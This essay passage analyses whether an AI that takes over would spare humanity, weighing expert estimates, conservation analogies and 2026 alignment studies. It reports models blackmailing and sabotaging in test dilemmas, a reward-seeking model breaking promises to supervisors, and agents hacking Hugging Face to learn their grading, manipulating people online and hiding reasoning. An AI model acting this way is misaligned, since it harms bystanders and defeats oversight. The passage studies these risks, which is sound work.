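Yudkowsky, like Soares, was answering people who think the solar system is large enough for even an indifferent AI to leave humans alone, which is a narrower target than many of these readers assumed. In a follow-up he wrote that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and that the argument depends almost entirely on that condition. In the earlier inequality, V > C + wH, w is zero for an indifferent AI, so it takes the sunlight whenever that gains it anything. Christiano's argument is about an AI whose w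 is tiny but positive, so both arguments can be right.

Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted to keep people alive would not need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. Growing their food takes much more light, but still a tiny part of the Sun's output.

The half-billionth in the sunlight argument is a share of one star's light, while Christiano's billionth is a share of everything an AI could ever reach. An AI that spread to other galaxies would lose a negligible amount to the hole in the collectors, and nearly all of its loss from sparing people would come from the early delay. The hole would be the main loss only for an AI that stayed in the solar system.

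An AI content with a few gigawatts could spare people without giving up anything it wanted. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such an AI, because a company would regard it as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also argues that an AI with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that more energy would always advance. The first argument is about what companies want to sell, and it applies to AI in general without showing that every ambitious AI would want all of the Sun's energy.

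### A share of resources or a place in a ranking

"Caring slightly" about humans can describe two different motives. An AI might be willing to use a small share of its resources to keep humans alive. Or it might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but rank people below every other use of the same resources. The fact that sparing people would take few resources helps only with the first motive.

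A commenter on Greenblatt's notes illustrated the second motive with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys peaches every time, unless they get tired of them, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit money on apples.

Suppose two AIs can each reach a billion galaxies, and sparing humans would require either one to give up one galaxy. The first reserves a billionth of its resources, or one galaxy, for human survival, so people live. The second assigns 1,000 units of value to a galaxy used for whatever it likes best and only 10 to human survival, so it keeps the galaxy and lets people die.

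Making the two AIs richer changes only one of the decisions:

| Galaxies within reach | Most the first AI would pay | Most the second AI would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 galaxies | 0.01 galaxies |
| 1 billion | 1 galaxy | 0.01 galaxies |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 galaxies | 0.01 galaxies |

The second AI is more generous than the first when both have few resources. But its generosity does not grow with its resources, so telling it that a galaxy is only a billionth of what it owns would not make it more willing to give one up.

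Even a fairly strong preference of the second kind may not be enough to save people. A reader of the blog version of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person killed and can get 1,000 units from a star. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. The reader concluded that it would slow its expansion to keep people alive. That holds only if the AI would lose fewer than eight million stars by waiting, and a galaxy like ours has about 100 billion. If waiting meant losing one such galaxy, the AI would have to value each life about 12,500 times as much to make the delay worthwhile.

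Greenblatt says he means the first motive, a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources even after discovering how much that billionth could achieve. He thinks this motive is natural because humans have it. He argues that even people who try to do the most good overall would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, or wipe out an alien species for its land when leaving it alone required giving up so little. He accepts that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would spare nobody.

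His critics reply that people behave this way because they are bad at responding to large numbers, and that a superintelligence would not have this weakness. One critic calculated how much computing a superintelligence would give up by sparing one person. Matter arranged as efficiently as physics may allow could perform about 10^35 operations per second per kilogram. If an 80-kilogram person needs 100 times their weight in supplies and surroundings, keeping that person alive for one second means giving up about 10^39 operations, roughly what all today's computers could do in three billion years.

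The evidence from humans is weaker than Greenblatt makes it sound, since nobody has ever had the chance to trade a planet for a galaxy. Yudkowsky similarly says that unambitious people's lack of interest in ruling the universe proves little, because no one has offered it to them. But the critics have no evidence about a superintelligence's preferences either. They assume its goals would be built so that it values each extra galaxy as much as the last.

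An AI's willingness to give up a share of its resources for humans might also not be enough. It might have many other slight concerns, each set back by the delay, and together they might outweigh its concern for people. Another commenter on the notes pointed out that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans. Protecting all of them and their ecosystems would take far more resources than moving people into shelters.

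### Concern for something other than living people

In reply to Christiano, Soares conceded that it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something "kinda like humans". But he expects that such an AI would build an improved imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as sparing anyone.

He and Yudkowsky develop the point in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up millions of preferences from its surroundings, and that one of them leads it to spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They still expect this to go badly, partly because the AI could act on that preference in so many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, hold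 people forever to the moral standards of the 2020s, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.

An AI's other preferences would interfere too. Another page of the supplement, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, compares this with how people think about nature. Few people who want to preserve wildlife would keep every detail of it if they had a choice. Screwworm flies lay eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out through the flesh. People with good enough technology might at least alter the larvae to numb their victims. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might remove their loneliness or their music.

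Greenblatt thinks an AI is fairly likely to have a simpler motive, respect for what existing intelligent beings actually want. An AI with that motive would have no reason to create humans if none existed, but it would avoid killing those it found. One commenter called this a very narrow target and argued that anyone who could expect to hit it would have solved most of the problem of making AI safe. Greenblatt answered that even if the target is narrow, human preferences include some of this respect.

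The supplement lists many terrible things a slightly caring AI could do, but the number of possibilities does not make them probable. Developers train an AI on human writing and to satisfy human users, rather than picking one at random from everything that could exist. How likely the bad outcomes are depends on whether that training is enough to produce the right kind of concern.

### Payment from other civilisations

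An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if someone else gave it something in return. Greenblatt attributes about 60 per cent of his case for slight concern to exchanges of this kind and 40 per cent to the AI's own preferences.

An alien civilisation that valued human survival could later meet the AI and give it something in return for having spared humans. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation between parties that can never communicate. Each works out what the other would do and acts as if they had made a deal. For example, a civilisation that had built a safe AI might treat its own neighbours better if it predicted that AIs elsewhere would spare their makers in return. This can only influence an AI that accepts such reasoning, and Soares wrote that one well-known version has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it.

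Even willing buyers might not want living humans on Earth. They might prefer frozen specimens, or copies of human minds that the AI could store using few resources and sell to several buyers. The reader who commented on Redwood Research's copy of the notes thought aliens would have to be sad about losing humans in particular, so that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for the loss. That reader gave all the routes to slight concern, including trade, no more than a 10 to 15 per cent chance. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for people as death.

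This is the most speculative part of the case for survival, because it depends on the existence and preferences of beings nobody has observed. It accounts for more than half of Greenblatt's confidence.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's figures all assume that misaligned AIs have already gained effectively all power over the world. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. If the AIs had no motive to keep people alive, he expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He estimates the chance of avoiding this in four steps:

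1. The AIs have at least slight concern, their own or paid for by others, with a probability of about 85 per cent.
2. Slight concern fails to save people about 20 per cent of the time. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70.
3. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people. This reduces the failure rate from 20 to about 15 per cent and raises the result to 72 per cent.
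4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which improves the odds a little further.

He concludes that industrial expansion has about a 25 per cent chance of killing a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone.

He also gives a 4 per cent chance of extinction because AIs actively want people dead or drastically altered, and a further 5 per cent, if expansion has not already killed everyone, because killing people helps AIs take or keep power. Together with expansion, these causes come to about 23 per cent, which he rounds up to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, which brings the expected death toll across all cases to about half of all people.

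The 20 per cent in the second step covers three exceptions, one of which is impatience. The delay would matter little only to an AI that values distant future resources nearly as much as present ones. An AI that discounted the future by 3 per cent a year, as many investors do, would lose about a quarter of 1 per cent of its expected value by waiting a month, which is 2.5 million times a billionth. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also gain less from taking over and be more willing to accept a deal with humans instead.

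Another exception is a race between AIs that cannot agree to slow down together, as in Christiano's account of wars between AIs. In such a race, each AI has more to lose from delay.

The last exception is error, since an AI might care slightly about people but never act on it. Greenblatt writes that human organisations almost never do a good job on tiny priorities that need few resources and have little to do with their main work. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might do better, but he does not explain why in any detail.

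His result depends heavily on the first step. The table repeats the calculation with the same 15 per cent failure rate but different starting values. It omits the small adjustment for AIs that do not want to expand quickly.

| Chance of slight concern | Chance that it exists and is enough | Chance that it is absent or fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 72% | 28% |
| 50% | 43% | 57% |
| 12% (about the reader's figure) | 10% | 90% |

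In a later comment Greenblatt became less optimistic. He put the chance that AIs would care enough on their own account to spare humans at 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would give them enough reason at 75 per cent, provided they cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and of something close to extinction to about 25 per cent.

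John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, expects a takeover to be much deadlier. He gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that AI kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If AI does take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

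That last figure follows only if almost none of the futures with few deaths involve a takeover. The two deadlier outcomes have a combined probability of 37 per cent. If about half of humanity dies in the less deadly of the two, the expected deaths are 33 per cent of humanity, which is 89 per cent of 37. Levin therefore gives almost no probability to a takeover that most people survive, the outcome that slight concern for humans is supposed to produce.

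His main reason is that people would fight an industry that was boiling the oceans, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. He also compares the outcomes to airliner crashes, where about half of the fatal accidents kill everyone on board and few kill around half of those aboard. The comparison supports his view that partial extermination is unlikely, but it gives no reason to expect that everyone would die rather than that nearly everyone would survive. For that, he relies on the argument about resistance, which is weaker against an AI strong enough to move people into shelters before the damage begins.

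Yudkowsky and Soares are even more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They add that the title of their book doesn't express certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save the friend.

Greenblatt doubts that the disagreement should change what anyone does, because humanity would lose control of its future either way. Christiano likewise calls the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

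### How people treat species they care about slightly

Humans are the only known example of a powerful species with some concern for weaker ones, so conservation is the closest thing to evidence of what slight concern achieves. People spend very roughly $100 billion a year protecting nature, about a thousandth of the world's income.

Conservation usually helps. In 2024, Penny Langhammer and colleagues reviewed 665 trials of conservation measures and found that two-thirds improved the state of nature or slowed its decline, according to Mongabay. Removing introduced species, restoring habitat and managing protected areas worked especially well, and the largest measurable benefits were on islands.

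Mountain gorillas are one of the best-known conservation successes. In the early 1980s only about 250 lived in the Virunga volcanoes, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A survey in 2015 and 2016 found 604. Rangers patrol the forest and remove snares, vets treat injured gorillas, and tourists pay high fees to see them. Bostrom used gorillas as an example of animals whose fate depends on humans, and for mountain gorillas that dependence has worked out fairly well. But gorillas are large, appealing and profitable, and few other wild animals receive veterinary care.

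The snail darter, a fish about as long as a finger, had none of those advantages. A biologist found it in 1973 in the Little Tennessee River, where the Tennessee Valley Authority was building the Tellico Dam. Five years later, in *TVA v. Hill*, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Endangered Species Act forbade completing the dam, even though the government had already spent more than $100 million on it. A committee that could exempt the dam refused to, partly because the dam was a poor investment even when nearly finished. Congress then exempted the dam itself, and the river above it became a reservoir in late 1979.

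The fish survived. Biologists had moved some to other rivers, and searches found more populations elsewhere. In 2022 the government took it off the list of threatened species, and some biologists now class it with a more widespread fish. The case resembles Greenblatt's shelters in that the builders took the habitat and other people kept the animal alive elsewhere at little cost. It also shows how a project that benefits hardly anyone can go ahead despite concern for an animal, when the project's supporters have more influence.

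Other species died out although saving them would probably have been cheap. The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a small bat found only on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean. Biologists watched its numbers fall for years before the government approved an attempt to breed it in captivity in 2009. By then, the rescue team could find only one bat and failed to catch it. The little spotted kiwi's louse died out when conservationists moved the birds, and saving it would have cost even less. Both look like cases of Greenblatt's third exception, a cheap priority that people neglected.

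Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement's page on conservation that people protect the animals they find interesting or beautiful. They contrast pandas with the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog, which they think died out in obscurity. The earwig is a fair example, since it lived only on St Helena, where people carried away the stones it sheltered under and introduced predators that probably ate it. But biologists were fascinated by the frog because the female raised her young in her stomach, and the main suspected cause of its disappearance is a fungal disease that nobody had identified at the time, so it is a poor example.

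Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* argued over whether national parks are an encouraging precedent. Governments protect about a sixth of the world's land in some form, and the Earth makes up about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the planets, so an AI as generous as people are could easily spare it. But people tend to protect land that is bad for farming or building. To an AI that had just taken over, the Earth would be the most useful planet, because all the mines and factories would already be there.

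People spend about a thousandth of their income on nature, a million times more than a billionth, and species still die out. One reason is that protecting every threatened species would cost several times what people now spend and would get in the way of farms and towns. This reason would mostly not apply to a patient AI without rivals, because sparing humans would take a far smaller share of its resources than saving species takes of people's. The kind of neglect that killed the louse would still be a risk, as would a preference for some other animal over humans.

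## Whether training makes AI less indifferent

Unlike gorillas, which had no part in forming human motives, people help form the motives of AI. Developers choose what to train a system on, test the result, and can retrain it or refuse to release it. If this gives an AI some concern for people, premise 4 of the habitat-destruction argument, that the AI may give human survival no weight, is false for that AI. Experiments show that training can change behaviour a great deal, but the change often depends on the situation or on what the system predicts will earn a high score.

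### Barnett's case against analogies

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people often misuse analogies when they discuss AI risk. In his view, readers mistake comparisons with chimpanzees or aliens for arguments when writers offer them as illustrations. Readers then get the impression that someone has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave, even when nobody does.

Barnett also saw a double standard in how readily people who worry about AI reject comparisons that make it look harmless, such as those with a toaster or Google Maps. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra had pointed out that programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, which is not how developers make modern AI. Barnett accepted this but asked whether the comparison with chimpanzees was any better. He offered his own picture, which he described as evocative rather than an argument, of people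 deliberately shaping AIs to do human jobs, training them on human writing, and inspecting and selecting them.

The objection works well against using gorillas or anthills to predict what AI will do, but real extinctions are still counterexamples to the idea that only hostility is dangerous. One reader, replying to Barnett, suggested ranking analogies below both explicit models and statistics from comparable cases. By that rule, experiments on real AI systems should count for more than analogies to gorillas or toasters.

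Cotra's point about Google Maps also counts against Barnett's picture. Developers reward behaviour but do not write the motives behind it, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game. It learned to run to the right, where the coin had been during training, and nobody could distinguish this from pursuing the coin until the coin was somewhere else.

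### How training could produce concern, or only the appearance of it

A language model first learns to predict human writing. To do this well, it has to represent what people want, fear and consider wrong. This knowledge doesn't guarantee concern, since a swindler also understands what victims care about. The writing it learns from also includes many stories about AIs that turn on people.

Developers train the model on examples of good conduct and sometimes on written principles. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document that explains how Claude should act and why. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another program, scores only what it can detect in the model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

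A model trained this way might come to care about people, or it might learn to avoid whatever the grader penalises. For an AI that cares only about its score, the penalty it expects replaces the harm to people in the earlier inequality. It takes a resource when its gain, V, is greater than the cost, C, plus that expected penalty:

V > C + qP,

where q is the chance that a grader notices and P is the penalty. Suppose the AI would gain 10 after costs and the penalty is 50. If the chance of detection is one half, the expected penalty is 25 and the AI leaves the resource alone. If the chance is one in ten, the expected penalty is 5 and it goes ahead. The size of the harm makes no difference unless it affects the penalty.

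An AI that behaves well only while people can check its work and penalise it is still indifferent. Its good behaviour would not last in the case the habitat-destruction argument describes, where nobody can stop the AI.

### Teaching a model why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report some of the best evidence that training can do more than suppress particular acts. They gave Claude models fictional dilemmas in which causing harm would help the model achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. In the three main tests, the model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

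They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it took the harmful option. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Added training | Amount | Average rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Declining to do harm in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
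| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set of examples helped surprisingly little, even though each showed an AI declining to do something very similar to what it could do in the test. Adding the reasons for declining helped much more. The advice examples were the least like the tests, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much training on the dilemmas that closely resembled the tests, and they gave the best overall result on a broader set of alignment tests.

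The quality of the advice mattered. In the final step of preparing these examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. They suspect that a model without this training treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as fictional AIs do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

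These results are encouraging, but the tests cover deliberate harm, such as a model blackmailing an engineer to remove an obstacle. Training could stop a model from ever blackmailing anyone and still leave it indifferent to people it harms by accident.

In the same experiments, training on dilemmas that resembled the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

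Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, gave a less hopeful summary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which show that some methods generalize much better than others, but it suggests that the advice experiment was a favourable case.

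### Learning to please the grader

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks meant to make the model harmless. Developers do much of their reinforcement learning to make models better at coding and other work, and this training may have a different effect.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model is trying to do what its developers intended or whatever its grader would reward. Normally both aims lead to the same behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot show which the model is pursuing. The study used several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

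To change what the model believed, they trained two copies of it on thousands of fake memos, articles and papers they had generated. In the first copy's set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. The second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. They could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

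| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so 87 per cent was close to its normal rate. A test on falsifying regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

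The late model was honest mainly when it believed honesty would earn a high score, so the 9 per cent figure alone could mislead someone into thinking it was fairly honest.

The researchers also tested choices that hardly matter, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or European law more often as training went on. When the disagreement was between two of those three, training changed the model's choices much less. This suggests that the model was learning to follow the grader rather than authority in general.

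To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a grader, users or company leaders. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The growth in o3's deference to the grader was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the released model may behave differently, but the results show that training for ability alone can push a model towards pleasing its grader. Removing the tendency may be hard, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets high scores, so training does not correct it. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

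### Harm to bystanders

An AI agent is a system that acts on a computer by itself. If one damaged a third party's property while working on an unrelated task, that would be the nearest small-scale equivalent of habitat destruction. Several incidents in 2026 came close to this.

The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked the company to find out how they were being graded. OpenAI agents also attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software. Hugging Face had information the agents could use and was not their enemy or competitor, so the attack on it is a fairly good example of harm without hostility. It is also an example of the interest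 in graders that Højmark and colleagues measured.

Many AI safety researchers see these incidents as a crisis for alignment, while Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and the one held by cybersecurity specialists. Better isolation might have prevented the harm, but it would not have changed what the agents were willing to do, which is the evidence about indifference.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real third parties during cybersecurity tests. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

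These four cases are weaker evidence of indifference than they first appear, because an AI that thinks it is in a simulation might attack a computer even if it cares about real people. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and to a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". A model's concern for people offers them little protection if it can convince itself that nobody real will suffer.

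A separate case is harder to explain as a mistake about the internet, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online. These included manipulating people, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post about the book of the same name (So8res is Soares's username).

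It is difficult to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about one case in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the four known cases at that level of severity or above, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had little opportunity or reason to attack anyone. Neither total is limited to occasions when harming a bystander would have helped with the task, so neither gives a useful rate.

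Controlled tests can create those occasions. For example, an agent might be able to finish a job faster by deleting a stranger's files. Researchers could vary the value of the files while keeping the time saved, the instructions and the chance of detection the same. An agent with some concern would delete the files less often as the harm grew, while an indifferent agent would delete them equally often whatever their value. Researchers could also change what the agent believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, to see whether the concern depended on being checked.

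Some benchmarks measure harm to third parties, such as the disclosure of private information. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, including privacy violations. It improved the scores in all ten without making the models less capable. This shows that developers can train away many failures once they can measure them. The result is weaker evidence that the models are concerned about third parties, because a model can also improve on a benchmark by learning what the benchmark rewards.

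### What tests reveal about more capable systems

If an agent harms bystanders to finish a minor task in a test, its concern for them is unreliable. Passing the test is less informative, because the result applies mainly to similar situations.

Testing can still miss rare failures. If an agent passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 3,000 failures.

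As AI becomes more capable, it could also gain more by causing harm, and the harm could be greater. An agent that gives up ten minutes to save a stranger's files has shown that it values the files more than the ten minutes, but not that it would give up a galaxy's worth of resources to avoid harming people. Killing everyone is vastly worse than deleting files, though, so an AI whose concern grew in proportion to the harm might refuse to do it even for a galaxy. Present tests cannot show whether an AI's concern grows in that way.

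A highly capable AI might also recognise a test, or know that nobody could punish it. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because models can recognise such statements as a test and answer accordingly. Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

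There is no agreed way to turn this kind of evidence into an estimate of risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AIs might try to take control. Companies publish alignment benchmark results, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game the benchmarks.

The most detailed attempt at an overall judgement is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Its three main reasons are that the models probably cannot do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop many of the remaining dangers. The company lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models recognise tests more often than it thinks.

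METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

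METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was reviewing them. The criticism is therefore credible, though it concerns the strength of Anthropic's evidence and is not a finding that the models are dangerous.

The habitat-destruction scenario begins with an AI able to take over the planet's resources, so limited ability offers no reassurance there. People would have to rely instead on the alignment evidence that METR found inadequate.

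### Whether indifference is a fair default

The case for assuming indifference is that nobody has shown how to give an AI a lasting concern for people. Training selects for behaviour, and a model optimizing only for a high score can behave perfectly while people are checking. In recorded cases from 2026, agents harmed outsiders to complete a minor task. As AI does more work that people cannot check, concern that depends on a grader would matter less.

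The case against the habitat destruction analogy is that developers train an AI on the writing of people who mostly care about one another, and work hard to make it considerate. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones (evhub (2025), *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*).

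When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, many people took it as evidence that AI would be hard to control. If it was, the rarity of such threats from later assistants is evidence against that view. An AI that reliably followed instructions also would not need to care about people for their own sake to avoid killing everyone, since almost any reasonable set of instructions would rule that out.

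Complete indifference is therefore a poor default assumption about an AI built by today's methods. The advice experiment is hard to explain if training teaches only a list of forbidden acts. But dependable concern is an equally poor assumption, because the same methods have produced models whose good behaviour weakens in unfamiliar situations or changes with what they believe about the grader. The evidence best supports assuming that such an AI has real concern in some situations and none in others. It is unknown whether an AI that no longer had to answer to anyone would have this concern, but if it did, even slight concern might be enough to save people.

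The answer may also depend on how developers train AI. Training gives people an opportunity to influence what AI becomes, and gorillas never had a comparable opportunity with humans. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results seems to push models towards pleasing the grader, while teaching them reasons seems to push them towards broader concern. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026.
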